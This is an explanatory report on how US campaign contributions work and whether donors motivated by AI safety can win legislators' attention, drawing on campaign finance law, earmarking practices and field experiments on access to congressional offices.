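# Issue-identified donors and legislators' attention to AI safety

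## How political money and legislative attention work in the US Congress

Candidates for the US Congress fund their campaigns with private money. General donors give out of party loyalty, ideology, acquaintance or business interest. Other donors care about one issue above the rest, and they are called issue-identified donors when a legislator's office knows which issue prompted the gift. They hope their money will affect what the legislator does in office. Since 2025, these donors have visibly included people who fear severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. The policy aim of preventing that harm is called AI safety.

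On 20 October 2025 Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, announced that he was running for the House of Representatives. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, posted on the forum LessWrong the same day, Eric Neyman (2025) wrote that he planned to give Bores $7,000, the legal maximum. He was motivated by AI risk, and Bores had steered the RAISE Act, a bill on the dangers of the most advanced AI models, through the New York legislature. The money might help Bores win. If he won, it might also make him more willing to take calls from people like Neyman, or to keep working on AI when other business competed for his time. Or it might not change his conduct at all, since he had put AI safety first before he received the money.

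### The channels

Neyman's gift would be hard money, a contribution made directly to a campaign. *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, gives the limit as $3,500 per person per election. The $7,000 covers both the primary and the general election, which count separately, and a candidate who loses the primary returns the second half. Companies and unions may not give hard money from their own funds, but an individual may support as many candidates as he or she likes. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the limit on each donor's total, which had been $48,600 to all federal candidates together in the 2013–14 cycle. A donor can now give the maximum to twenty candidates, $140,000 in all.

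A campaign must identify everyone who gives it more than $200 in an election cycle. According to *Individual contributions*, the FEC's guide to the reporting form, the campaign discloses each donor's name, address, employer and occupation, along with the date and amount of the gift. The form has no field for a motive. A table of gifts published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, includes a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic who gave Bores $7,000. The filing doesn't show whether AI risk was the reason, so the campaign has to find out some other way, such as through a donation link that marks where the donor came from.

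A traditional political action committee, or PAC, pools money from many donors and gives it to candidates. One person may contribute up to $5,000 a year. The PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election if it registered at least six months ago, has more than 50 contributors and has supported at least five federal candidates. Like a campaign, it reports its donors and its spending. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a PAC of this kind, funded by its employees. It had raised $119,019 and had not yet chosen any candidates when Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) appeared in May.

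Super PACs may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate their advertising with them, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. They grew out of two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend their own funds on independent election advertising, and in *SpeechNow.org*, an appeals court removed the limits on gifts to committees that only fund such advertising. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that one Anthropic researcher gave $790,000 to a committee supporting Bores, more than a hundred times the hard-money limit. Campaigns still value a dollar of hard money more. The strategist Brendan Steinhauser told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first, because they cannot control what an outside group does and its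 mistakes can hurt them.

Super PACs must name their donors, but the original source of the money may stay hidden when the named donor is itself an organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. That organisation is often a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may do political work and need not publish its donors. When a 501(c)(4) pays for advertising that calls for a candidate's election or defeat, it reports the spending but names only contributors who designated money for that purpose, as the CRS report *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) explains. *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026), by the campaign finance group Issue One, found that the four main party-aligned super PACs for congressional races took $197.7 million from affiliated groups that don't disclose their donors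 between January 2025 and June 2026. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, estimated that non-profits and shell companies with undisclosed donors spent at least $1.9 billion on the 2024 federal races. A donor who uses this route can still tell a legislator privately about the gift. Anyone who studies issue donors through public filings will therefore miss some of the largest.

A person may give a national party committee $44,300 a year, and more for special accounts. The Supreme Court made it easier for parties to use such money to support their candidates on 30 June 2026, when it struck down the limits on coordinated spending between them in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*. Justice Elena Kagan, whose dissent Ballotpedia quotes, warned that a donor could now give a party up to half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills. The majority answered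 that the rules on earmarking remain. Under those rules, a donation to a party counts toward the donor's limit for a candidate if the donor directs the party to use it for that candidate, but not if the donor merely hopes the party will do so. Enforcement is also a concern, since the FEC needs four votes for any major enforcement action and had only three commissioners in July 2025.

### Where the law draws the line

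Donors may use any of these channels in the hope of some benefit, but federal law punishes giving in exchange for an official act. An official commits bribery by corruptly accepting something of value, which can be a campaign contribution, in return for being influenced in an official act (Congressional Research Service, *Campaign Contributions and the Ethics of Elected Officials*, 2016). In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an elected official who asks for a contribution commits extortion only if the money comes in return for "an explicit promise or undertaking" to act. The bargain need not be written or spoken if the evidence as a whole proves it existed, but a contribution followed by a helpful vote is not enough proof.

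A related offence, the illegal gratuity, covers rewards for official acts and does not require a bargain. In practice it rarely applies to campaign contributions, even those given to thank a member of Congress for a bill, because the statute concerns what officials receive personally. A contribution goes to a campaign committee, and the candidate may not spend that committee's money on private expenses.

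Courts have treated meetings with donors as lawful. In *United States v. Carpenter*, a federal court observed that elected officials "must ration their time" and commonly consider contributions when they do. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held unanimously that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not in itself an official act. An official act requires the official to make a decision on a specific government matter, or to press or advise another official to make one.

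Congress also may not limit contributions in order to stop donors from getting access. "Ingratiation and access . . . are not corruption", the majority wrote in *Citizens United*. Chief Justice John Roberts repeated the line in *McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission* (2014), in which the Supreme Court removed the limit on a donor's total giving. He called it a central feature of democracy that people support candidates who share their beliefs and that the winners respond to those concerns. In 2001 the Court had still accepted a donor's "undue influence" as a ground for regulation. Its 2026 decision on party spending overruled that precedent and left one permissible aim, preventing the exchange of money for official acts or the appearance of it. So an office does not break bribery law by seeing its AI safety donors sooner than other constituents and listening to them longer.

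### Why attention is scarce, and how to measure it

Access is valuable because members of Congress cannot attend to everything. They introduce thousands of bills in each two-year Congress and pass few of them. Their staffs are small, and one aide commonly covers several subjects. Committees have time for a limited number of hearings, the chair chooses the topics, and each member gets a few minutes with a witness. Campaign finance legislation has moved slowly under these limits. Members have introduced dozens or hundreds of bills on the subject in every Congress since the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service, but about thirty years passed between the two most prominent statutes, those of 1971 and 2002. AI legislation faced similar competition for attention in June 2026. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), an NPR story carried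 by Michigan Public, Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said the main dispute so far was "whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation at all".

Neyman argued that a representative whose first priority was AI safety might get $1 billion for it into a $7 trillion federal budget, because individual members can often shape small parts of very large bills. Molly White, a researcher who is critical of the technology industry, told NPR that one fairly junior member would probably have little effect on AI regulation over the next couple of years. Both could be right, because few colleagues will fight over a modest budget line, but a major law in practice needs sixty votes in the Senate.

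Issue attention is the share of a legislator's speech, bills, hearings and staff time that goes to one issue. It is measured as a share because a member who talks more about AI may be talking more about everything. Researchers cannot observe all of this activity, so they count the parts that are on the public record.

Floor speeches are the easiest to count, since Congress publishes them as searchable text. But they take little effort to make, and members can insert remarks they never delivered. A search for "artificial intelligence" will also return speeches on chip factories, jobs and faked videos along with the few on catastrophic risk, so researchers have to read or carefully sort the results.

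Sponsoring a bill usually takes an office more work than cosponsoring one, which takes almost none, so sponsorship is better evidence of a member's priorities. Counts that treat the two alike are misleading. Bill counts also miss proposals that members write into larger bills. For example, the DISCLOSE Act, which would reveal more about political donors, passed the House in 2019 and 2021 as part of a much broader elections bill, and a tally of stand-alone bills would not show either vote.

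Questions at hearings are a revealing measure of attention because members have so little time to ask them. But only committee members can ask them, and only on subjects the chair has put on the agenda, so a member who cares a great deal about AI but sits on the wrong committee will score zero. Any member can write to agencies and companies and say precisely what they want, but no complete public collection of these letters exists, and a signature may represent five minutes of an aide's time. Press releases and social media posts are plentiful, but they are the measure most likely to reflect what voters, reporters or donors want to hear. None of these counts includes the hours staff spend drafting or private conversations with committee chairs, which may matter more than any speech.

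### Three effects to keep apart

A contribution could affect a sitting legislator in three ways. It could get the donor a meeting, change the legislator's priorities so that the office spends more time on the donor's issue, or change votes or the content of laws. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others. A member may meet a donor and then do nothing, or give many speeches on AI safety without ever voting on it, because most bills never reach a vote. For a cause that few legislators have thought about, a change in priorities may well be the effect to look for, since on many questions legislators have no settled position to change.

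Money can also affect Congress without influencing any legislator, by helping to decide who wins a seat. Neyman was counting mainly on this effect, and he tried to estimate its size. He guessed that it takes $300 to win one more vote in that primary, so $300,000 would bring 1,000 votes. He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, which implies a cost of about $190,000 for each percentage point of winning probability. He then estimated that money given on the first day is worth two and a half times as much, because it signals strength and attracts endorsements, and made a small deduction for the hostile spending it might provoke. That left about $85,000 per point, so a $7,000 gift would raise the chance of victory by less than a tenth of a point. Neyman acknowledged that he had no good source for the cost of a vote and warned readers not to trust the figures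 very much.

### Selection

Donors' influence on legislators is hard to measure mainly because donors choose people who already agree with them. Neyman picked Bores for his record, and the Anthropic employees in Transformer's analysis favoured candidates who wanted stricter AI rules than their opponents did.

Suppose that 20 of 100 legislators already care about an issue and each give ten speeches a year on it, while the other 80 give one each. Donors who care about the issue support 16 legislators from the first group and four from the second, and their money has no effect.

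| | 20 recipients | 80 non-recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Already cared (10 speeches each) | 16 | 4 |
| Did not (1 speech each) | 4 | 76 |
| Total speeches | 164 | 116 |
| Average per legislator | 8.2 | 1.45 |

Recipients speak about the issue more than five times as often as non-recipients. Readers who saw that figure accurately reported in a newspaper would conclude that the donors had bought a great deal of attention.

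Comparing each legislator with his or her own past helps, but it can also fail. Suppose that eight of the sixteen interested recipients took up the issue only this year, for their own reasons, and that donors noticed and sent them money. Those eight gave only one speech each a year earlier, so the recipients' average has risen from 4.6 to 8.2. The non-recipients' average has stayed the same, so the money appears to have increased speeches even though it had no effect.

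A simple comparison can also understate the effect of donations. If donors gave only to twenty of the uninterested legislators and persuaded each to give two speeches instead of one, recipients would average 2 speeches and everyone else 3.25. The donations would have doubled the recipients' attention, but the comparison would make them look ineffective.

In a 2015 study summarised by The Journalist's Resource, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman wrote that scholars of campaign finance agreed on little except that the evidence was insufficient to establish what effects contributions have. To avoid selection bias, they randomly chose which congressional offices were told that the people requesting a meeting were donors. This is feasible for meeting requests, but donors who want results seldom give their money at random, so research on priorities and votes mostly relies on comparisons like the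 ones above, with whatever corrections the data allow.

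## How a legislator's office learns what a donor cares about

Unless a contribution decides the election, it can draw a legislator's attention to an issue only if someone in the office knows that the issue prompted it. Disclosure rules do little to provide that information, so donors and the groups that organise them have to tell the office themselves.

### What arrives with the money

With most contributions, a campaign learns only the details it must report, such as the donor's employer. For gifts too small to report individually, it must still record the donor's name and mailing address if the amount exceeds $50, according to the FEC's *Recording receipts*. A name and address reveal nothing about motive unless the staff know the person. An employer suggests more, but it often fits several motives. A donor who lists Anthropic may want light rules that let the company grow, or strict rules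 out of fear of the technology. The donor may also be giving because of abortion or taxes, or because the candidate is a friend.

The link a donor clicks can carry more information. Democratic campaigns usually take online gifts through ActBlue, a platform that lets them add a short tag, or refcode, to the end of a donation link. ActBlue's *Refcodes* explains that the campaign can then see how much money each tag brought in. ActBlue recommends a separate tag for every fundraising link and suggests giving supporters who raise money their own links. A tag shows only which link the donor clicked, so it reveals no issue if the link was in a general campaign email. If an environmental club sent the link to its members, the tag comes close to identifying the issue the donor cares about.

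Neyman's appeal for Alex Bores relied on this tool. Bores's website linked to the campaign's general donation form, while Neyman's link opened a separate form with "ai" in its name and carried the refcode "lw", for LessWrong. He asked readers to use this link so that Bores would know the money came from someone who cared about AI safety. When one reader asked whether donors should also write to the campaign, another replied that Bores already knew why they were giving, at least for people who used certain links.

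Tagged links miss some donors and include some people who have other reasons to give. ActBlue charges about 4%, or $280 on a $7,000 gift, so Neyman suggested that people who gave after the first day consider a bank transfer, which has no refcode. Neyman's post praised Bores's record on animal welfare and his bill for a land value tax, and a donation from a reader who cared mainly about those would have had the same tag.

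In a covering message, a donor can state the issue outright and name the bill they want passed, which they can't do with a refcode. But anyone can write such a message, and the campaign has to take the donor's word for it.

Campaigns also learn from bundlers, who collect other people's contributions for a candidate. A campaign may credit a bundler with a title, an invitation to an event, a tracking number or, in one of the FEC's examples, a handwritten note on a business card. The public learns about this credit only if the bundler is a registered lobbyist or a lobbyist's PAC and the total exceeds a threshold, which is $24,000 for 2026 according to the FEC's *Lobbyist bundling disclosure*. A bundler's identity can point to an industry, as with a retail lobbyist, or to an issue, as with the head of a gun rights group. Credit is a loose measure of what someone raised. In another FEC example,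 five people host an event that raises $25,000, and the campaign credits each of them with the full amount.

Finally, a PAC's name may reveal an issue, suggest an industry or give no clue to either. A gift from Anthropic's employee-funded PAC would be as hard to interpret as a filing that lists Anthropic as the donor's employer. ActBlue is also a PAC, and its name appears in many filings, but it shows only how the donor paid. The super PACs Affordable Chicago Now and Elect Chicago Women supported candidates in the 2026 Illinois primaries with biographical advertisements that never mentioned Israel. Dayen and Grim (2026) linked both to donors of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), which lobbies for close ties between the United States and Israel.

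### Earmarking through a conduit

Groups that want recipients to know which money came from their members have long used a legal device called earmarking. *Earmarked contributions*, a regulation in the eCFR (the online code of federal rules), defines an earmark as any written or spoken instruction that sends a contribution to a particular candidate. The person or PAC that receives the money and passes it on is called the conduit. Ordinary PACs and individuals may act as conduits, but companies, unions and super PACs may not.

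The FEC's guide *Earmarked contributions* (2018) describes what happens when a donor gives, say, $500 to a PAC and names a candidate to receive it. The PAC must forward the money within ten days, along with a report that gives the donor's name and address, the amount and, for gifts above $200, the donor's occupation and employer. The PAC also reports the gift to the FEC. Once a conduit such as this PAC has forwarded more than $200 to a candidate in an election cycle, the candidate's public filing must name the conduit too. The campaign therefore receives the PAC's name together with the donor's.

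When a PAC member earmarks $500 for a candidate, the money counts toward the member's limit. It also counts toward the PAC's limit only if the PAC exercises "direction or control" over the choice of candidate. A PAC may recommend candidates as long as its members make the choice. If 1,000 members each earmark $500 for the same candidate, the candidate receives $500,000 through a PAC that could give only $10,000 of its own money for the primary and general elections. If a company asks its executives for earmarked gifts and its PAC forwards them, however, the money counts toward both limits.

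Someone who only circulates a link, as Neyman did, isn't a conduit because they never receive the money. Neyman's name doesn't appear in the filings of the people he persuaded.

### How older groups made their money recognisable

EMILY's List has used earmarking since 1985, when Ellen Malcolm and 25 women met to raise money for Democratic women who supported abortion rights. The group chose the candidates and its members sent them contributions. According to The American Prospect (2008), it raised more than $350,000 within a year and helped elect Barbara Mikulski to the Senate, and in the 2006 cycle its members gave nearly $11 million to the candidates it recommended. Because the group endorsed only women who supported abortion rights, a candidate who received a cheque through it could tell what the donor cared about without a letter explaining it.

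A conduit can also speak for its donors on issues other than the one that led them to give. EMILY's List has members who gave because of abortion, but in January 2022 it announced that it would stop supporting Senator Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona Democrat, if she kept blocking changes to Senate rules that would let a voting rights bill pass. According to FactCheck.org's *EMILY's List/Women Vote!*, the group had spent nearly half a million dollars on her campaigns.

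AIPAC's PAC works on a larger scale. Its website lets members choose among endorsed candidates of both parties, and *Jeffries Misleads on AIPAC PAC Money* (Moore and Shaw, 2025) found that donors had to accept terms describing their gifts as earmarked through the PAC. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, told a radio host who asked about AIPAC money that its PAC could give him only $5,000 or $10,000 per cycle. That limit applies to the PAC's own money, but the PAC had also raised more than $1 million for him in earmarked gifts. By 31 July 2026 it had moved $45.9 million in the 2025–26 cycle, most of it earmarked, according to *Here Is How Much AIPAC Has Given to Every Member of Congress* (Moore, 2026). Donation records credit both the donor and AIPAC, according to AIPAC's website.

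The National Rifle Association (NRA) made its issue recognisable by grading candidates. *NRA PVF grades* (NRA-PVF, 2015) reserved the highest grade for legislators with excellent voting records who had also worked vigorously to promote gun rights. Candidates with no voting record could earn a separate grade based on their answers to a questionnaire. The NRA published the grades before elections and sent them to members in its magazine. Candidates it supported knew that the support was for their position on gun rights, and which votes would lose it.

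### When donors let only the campaign know

A public link to a donor group can hurt a candidate. AIPAC's support became a liability in many Democratic primaries in 2026. The Forward's *AIPAC is funneling pro-Israel money to candidates and covering its tracks* reported that the group responded by sending donors to web pages that passed their money directly to campaigns, so its name no longer appeared in public records. AIPAC could still collect the donors' details and show the campaigns how much it had raised.

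The pages ran on software from Democracy Engine, a payment company. Federal rules don't treat a donor's permission for an ordinary payment processor to transfer money as an earmark, which probably explains why the filings show no conduit. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2022-03* (2022) allowed company PACs to invite the public to give through such pages and to receive each donor's name, state, amount and chosen candidate in real time. Ackley reported in *Business Groups Sidestep Unpopular PACs With New Giving Avenue* that the National Retail Federation's page listed 31 lawmakers as "retail champions" and that the federation could show each campaign how many gifts had come through it. A researcher searching public filings for conduits would count these donors as ordinary individuals, although the campaigns knew which group had sent them.

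Patterns in the filings can still reveal a donor bloc. Dayen and Grim found 237 past donors to AIPAC or its super PAC who had given to both Donna Miller and Melissa Bean, two House candidates in Illinois. Most gave both women the same amount, even when the amount was unusual. One gave each of them $613, the number of commandments in the Torah. Another gave each $1,166.67, a third of the $3,500 limit, which looks like one gift split among three candidates. Miller's campaign raised about $242,000 before October 2025 and more than $1 million in the next three months, though her website didn't mention Israel.

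Candidates may decline to acknowledge the signal. When asked whether she welcomed AIPAC's support, Haley Stevens, a Michigan congresswoman running for the Senate, said that anyone who supported her did so because of her dedication to the people of Michigan (Associated Press story carried by Fortune, 2026). Her campaign may still have known where the money came from.

### What it costs to be identified

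A donor who wants a legislator to know which cause he or she supports usually has to make it public. The law forbids copying donors' details from public filings to ask for money or sell things, but journalists, activists and employers can still read them. A donor can avoid this by giving to a 501(c)(4), but then the money won't go to the candidate's campaign.

People who worry about AI have a particular reason to hesitate before donating, because many of them may want to work on it in government. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a LessWrong post that Neyman recommended to his readers, covers both political appointments and the civil service. About 4,000 political appointees serve the president's agenda, and the White House checks their loyalty. The post repeated a story about someone who lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years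 earlier. The civil service has about 2.4 million people, and federal law forbids hiring them based on political donations. But the Trump administration puts unusual weight on loyalty even there, and the post estimated that giving Democrats more than $10,000 made it about 20% harder to get a civil service job. It added that a public association with AI safety might be a bigger obstacle than party, and that this had also been true under President Biden.

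The 20% is one person's guess after talking to about seven people who work in policy. Neyman's own guesses were a 50% chance of a future administration that discriminates against donors and a 20% chance that a donation would then keep a technical researcher from getting a government job, which makes 10% overall. The expected harm from donating is then 0.1 × *p* × *r*, where *p* is the probability that the researcher would seek a government job and *r* is the value of having that person in government, as a fraction of the value of electing Bores. He estimated that a habit of giving to the few best candidates was worth about 0.2% of electing Bores, so giving makes sense when *p* × *r* is below 2%. For a typical technical researcher, he thought the product was at most 0.3%. He called it a close decision for people who work on AI policy, because they face more scrutiny and are more likely to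 want such jobs.

Some readers thought these fears were exaggerated. One commenter on Neyman's post wrote that nobody looks up other people's donations, and that a donor could easily explain having supported one of the few politicians who took AI risk seriously. The commenter added that JD Vance had called Donald Trump an idiot before becoming his vice president. Another reader replied that federal hiring is different because people do check donations there. Under the career post, a commenter argued that avoiding a donation for appearances' sake was itself typical of Democrats and might put off the Republicans it was meant to reassure. Others replied that Republican staff are just as careful about their records.

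The argument relied on anecdotes, and Vance's career is weak evidence of what will happen to an unknown applicant, whom a busy official can reject in a minute. The concern seems well founded for political appointments but much less certain for technical jobs in the civil service, where the career post itself reported little effect. If people follow the post's advice, campaign donors will mostly be engineers and researchers, and the policy specialists who could best explain a bill to a legislator will be missing from the donor list.

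### Can a donor be loyal only to an issue?

According to the career post, donors don't look neutral if they try to limit the damage by giving to both parties and letting it be known that only the issue matters. In its judgment, someone who had given to the wrong party would need a convincing change of heart and gifts about five times as large to the other side to make up for it.

A commenter suggested that the stigma would fade if such giving became common enough. Another doubted that it could become common, since most donors care more about their party than about any single issue. The first replied that a few hundred donors would be enough if a prominent news outlet noticed the same names behind candidates with particular views on AI, because people in Washington would then recognize the group. The commenter added that they already did, though arguably in a bad way.

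Another reader asked how much a person must give before a legislator hears "I will vote for whoever is better" on AI risk. The reply was that refusing to support anyone else is odd and hard to make credible, and that it changes little because most people give nothing to most politicians anyway. The post also advised donors to support some mainstream candidates in their party to avoid seeming obsessive. That would protect the donor's reputation but make it harder for an office to tell the donor from an ordinary party supporter.

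Organisations can show that they care about a single issue more easily than individuals can. AIPAC's claim to do so rests on thousands of gifts to members of both parties, which anyone can check. But a group can keep up a bipartisan record only while both parties have candidates who share its position. The NRA said it ignored party and graded candidates only on guns. In 2010 more than a quarter of Democratic candidates for federal office had an A from the NRA. By 2020 only one did, compared with 94% of Republicans, according to figures from the news site The Trace, cited by InfluenceWatch. Once the parties had divided so sharply over guns, few candidates in either had reason to think the NRA might switch sides.

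### What a signal needs in order to work

Refcode totals appear on a fundraising page that only authorised campaign staff can open. The aides who draft bills and prepare hearing questions work in the legislator's official office, so they may never learn that some donors care about AI safety unless the candidate or a fundraiser tells them.

The office also has to understand what the donor's label refers to. The tag "lw" means nothing to a fundraiser who has never heard of LessWrong, and "AI safety" can just as easily suggest protecting children from chatbots as preventing a catastrophe. The NRA's questionnaire avoided this problem by asking about specific policies. An AI safety donor can avoid it by naming a bill.

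The office must believe that donors give because of the issue and that future gifts depend on what the legislator does. Groups have a reason to claim credit for people who would have given anyway. Jeffries made this point about pro-Israel donors, saying that many lived in his Brooklyn district. Gifts to an established champion such as Bores are convincing evidence of what donors care about, but they don't show what the same donors would do if he lost interest in the issue.

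Finally, the sum has to be large enough to matter. The median House incumbent raised about $2.1 million in the 2023–24 cycle, so one gift of the $7,000 maximum is about a third of one percent of that. A commenter on Neyman's post calculated that 143 people giving the maximum would supply $1 million, or nearly half. But the campaign would have to recognise them as a group, because they would look like unrelated donors in its filings.

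## Whether contributions buy meetings

Legislators' offices may respond differently to a meeting request when they know the person gives money to campaigns. The strongest evidence comes from *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a field experiment that Kalla and Broockman ran in the summer of 2013 with a political group lobbying for a bill. Offices agreed to meet donors only slightly more often than constituents, but they sent more senior people to meet the donors. Every request concerned the same bill, so the experiment can't show whether people known to give because of an issue get better access than other donors.

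### The experiment

CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, wanted more cosponsors for a House bill to ban a chemical. It approached all 191 representatives of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. The paper doesn't name the party, but CREDO's emails told each office that the representative's "base" wanted the bill, which suggests they were Democrats. In each district, CREDO first found about a dozen of its own members who had given to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. It warned them that it might tell the office about their donations. The proposed attendees were therefore donors in every district, and CREDO varied only whether it told the office so.

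The researchers sorted the representatives into groups of three who were similar in ideology, environmental voting, years in Congress and several other respects. They then randomly picked one office in each group to hear about donors, while the other two heard about constituents. CREDO dropped one office after an employee sent it a request addressed to another member, which left 64 offices in the donor group and 127 in the constituent group.

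CREDO emailed the person who managed each representative's schedule. In one version, the subject line proposed a meeting with "local campaign donors" and the message called them "active political donors". In the other, the subject line said "local constituents" and the message said "concerned constituents". Both versions described the bill in the same words and asked for 30 minutes with the representative or, failing that, a member of staff. Neither claimed that the visitors had given to that representative, and CREDO sent no names or donation records in advance. Some staff may have assumed that the money had gone to their representative's campaign.

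The group sent only one reminder. Its employees knew which version each office had received, so they answered questions with prewritten replies. Before looking at any results, the researchers ranked by seniority the people an office might send. The table shows the most senior person each office offered, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Most senior person offered | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) |
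|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 3 (2.4%) | 5 (7.8%) |
| Chief of staff | 0 (0%) | 3 (4.7%) |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 4 (3.1%) | 4 (6.2%) |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 32 (25.2%) | 12 (18.8%) |
| Other district staff | 16 (12.6%) | 7 (10.9%) |
| No meeting | 72 (56.7%) | 33 (51.6%) |

Donors met the member or the chief of staff, who runs the office, in 12.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% for constituents. Including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff raises the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%, so most donors still met a junior aide or nobody.

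The paper's text gives 56.7% and 51.6% as the shares of offices that scheduled a meeting, but its table shows that these are the shares that did not. TIME reported that 86 offices agreed to meet, which matches the table, but it described the 19% and 5% as shares of the meetings rather than of all the offices that CREDO approached.

### How certain the difference is

To test whether the result could be luck, the researchers assumed that the word "donors" had made no difference to any office. They simulated the random draw many times and counted how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. This happened 0.6% of the time for access to a chief of staff or above and 0.5% of the time for access to any senior person. Both results hold up after a strict correction for making five comparisons. The figure was 7% for meetings with the representative in person and 26% for getting any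 meeting at all, so donors may have had no advantage on those two measures.

Chance is thus an unlikely explanation for the gap in seniority, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Sunlight Foundation's *Does money buy access in Washington?* (2014) reported that donors were about six times as likely to meet the member or the chief of staff. The published figures imply a ratio of about five, based on eight offices in one group and three in the other. For access to any senior person, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to about 25 percentage points, which ranges from a modest advantage to a very large one.

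The authors thought the true effect of giving was probably larger, since real donors often write large cheques and get to know the legislator, while CREDO changed only a few words in an email. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A blunt mention of donations in an email might also get more notice than the same fact in a fundraiser's files.

### What the emails compared

Offices in both groups knew which issue had prompted the request, but nobody told them why the visitors had donated. They could not have told apart someone who gave to a campaign out of party loyalty and later joined CREDO's effort on the chemical and someone who gave because of chemicals. The emails revealed that the visitors were donors, but this did not make them issue-identified donors as this report uses the term.

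The result still suggests that a group lobbying on a particular bill can reach more senior staff by mentioning that its members donate, even if they never gave to that office. A group concerned about AI safety could do the same, but it is unclear from the experiment whether showing that its members gave because of AI would help further. An office might take such donors more seriously because their money depends on how it handles AI. Or it might prefer a loyal party donor who will give again regardless.

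If 19% of offices offer ordinary donors a meeting with a senior person, as in the experiment, and 30% would do so for donors known to care about the bill, a direct comparison would need about 450 offices, half in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The House has 435 members, so researchers would have to include the Senate or repeat the experiment over several years.

### Evidence that disagrees

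Earlier and later experiments found no such advantage for donors. In *A Foot in the Door*, Chin, Bond and Geva (2000) asked 69 congressional staffers to make simulated scheduling decisions, and PACs fared no better than constituents. *Outsourced Congress* (Furnas 2020) reports a 2017 survey in which Furnas and his collaborators described a meeting request to 436 staffers in Washington and varied whether it came from a constituent, a donor to the member's campaign, or a lobbyist for either a consumer group or a large business. Staffers said they were no more likely to meet the donor than the constituent, and those who worked for Democrats said they were less likely to.

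Only about 5% of the staffers who received the survey answered it, and few people like to admit that they favour donors. The researchers tried to limit the second problem by showing each staffer only one version, so nobody had to rank a donor against a constituent. Furnas also didn't say whether the donor lived in the district, so the two groups differed in a way that CREDO's did not.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The survey asked staffers whether they would take the meeting themselves, and a typical respondent was a legislative assistant in his late twenties. In the CREDO experiment, too, the word "donors" had no clear effect on whether an office granted a meeting. The donors were more likely to reach people senior to that assistant, which the survey did not ask about.

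Local governments also seem to treat donors like anyone else, at least when the request is simple. In May 2019, political scientists at the University of California, Riverside, wrote to a council member in each of 1,392 municipalities in five large states, asking for copies of all emails the member had received in the past week. The sender claimed to be either a frequent political donor or a frequent voter. Senders who claimed to be donors were about one percentage point less likely to get a reply, a difference well within the range of chance, and the data rule out a donor advantage of more than about four points. Citing the state's public-records law raised the reply rate by nine points.

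This is good evidence that officials don't generally ignore people who aren't donors. It is weaker evidence about meetings, because the law already required most of these towns to provide the records, the reply usually came from staff, and a request for documents doesn't force an official to choose whom to see. Members of Congress do have to choose, because their time is limited. An official commission in the late 1970s found that the average representative spent only 1.1% of the working week with interest groups, or less than 40 minutes in a 60-hour week.

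### Evidence from lobbyists' own records

That figure comes from *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* (Liu 2022), a study of lobbyists for foreign governments and companies. Most researchers studying access can't observe requests that offices turned down, but lobbyists for foreign clients must report their contacts with officials and their campaign contributions to the Justice Department. Liu used software to search thousands of these reports from 1998 to 2019 and classify requests to congressional offices as successful or unsuccessful.

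The lobbyists sought access almost exclusively to legislators they had given money to. Those who had given were more likely to get it, and they found it easier to reach legislators than to reach staff. But giving was linked to success only when the legislator belonged to the lobbyist's party and had similar views.

Liu does not claim that the money caused the access. A lobbyist who has known a senator for years may donate and get calls returned because of the same friendship. Individual cases raise the same difficulty. According to the Washington Examiner's *Qatari foreign agents frequently donate to the congressional offices they lobby*, one agent for Qatar gave nearly $30,000 to committees linked to Senator Lindsey Graham between 2020 and 2025, and had more than 131 communications with Graham's office. The donations may have helped the agent gain access, or the agent may already have had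 access and donated to help keep a friendly senator in office.

The pattern suggests a limit on the CREDO result. CREDO was a liberal group that approached one party and spoke of the member's base, so the offices were probably already sympathetic. Donors may reach more senior people among their political allies and gain nothing elsewhere. That would be a serious restriction for a cause that needs votes from both parties.

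### Why an office might favour donors

The obvious explanation is that offices hope for future money. An office might want a first gift, or want to discourage a gift to an opponent. Gratitude fits less well, because CREDO never said that its members had given to the representative. If offices are thinking about future money, the representatives who worry most about money should favour donors most. Kalla and Broockman told the Sunlight Foundation that they had looked for this and found no difference between representatives in competitive and safe districts, or between those who had raised more and less. But with only 12 senior meetings in the donor group, they could have detected only a very large difference. They also argued that all representatives need money, because even those in safe seats face possible primary challenges and pay into party funds to obtain positions in the House. That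 may be right, but it makes the explanation harder to test.

Research on the Senate offers a little evidence that contributions don't buy meetings. *Citizen and lobbyist access to Members of Congress* describes requests for access from a citizen and a lobbyist to all 100 Senate offices. Senators who had relied more on contributions from lobbyists or the health sector were not clearly more willing to grant access. Identifying as a lobbyist seemed to help everywhere, and only eight offices asked whether the lobbyist had an interest in the senator's state. The article suggests that offices may see any lobbyist as a possible source of campaign funds. If so, the prospect of contributions could still help lobbyists get meetings.

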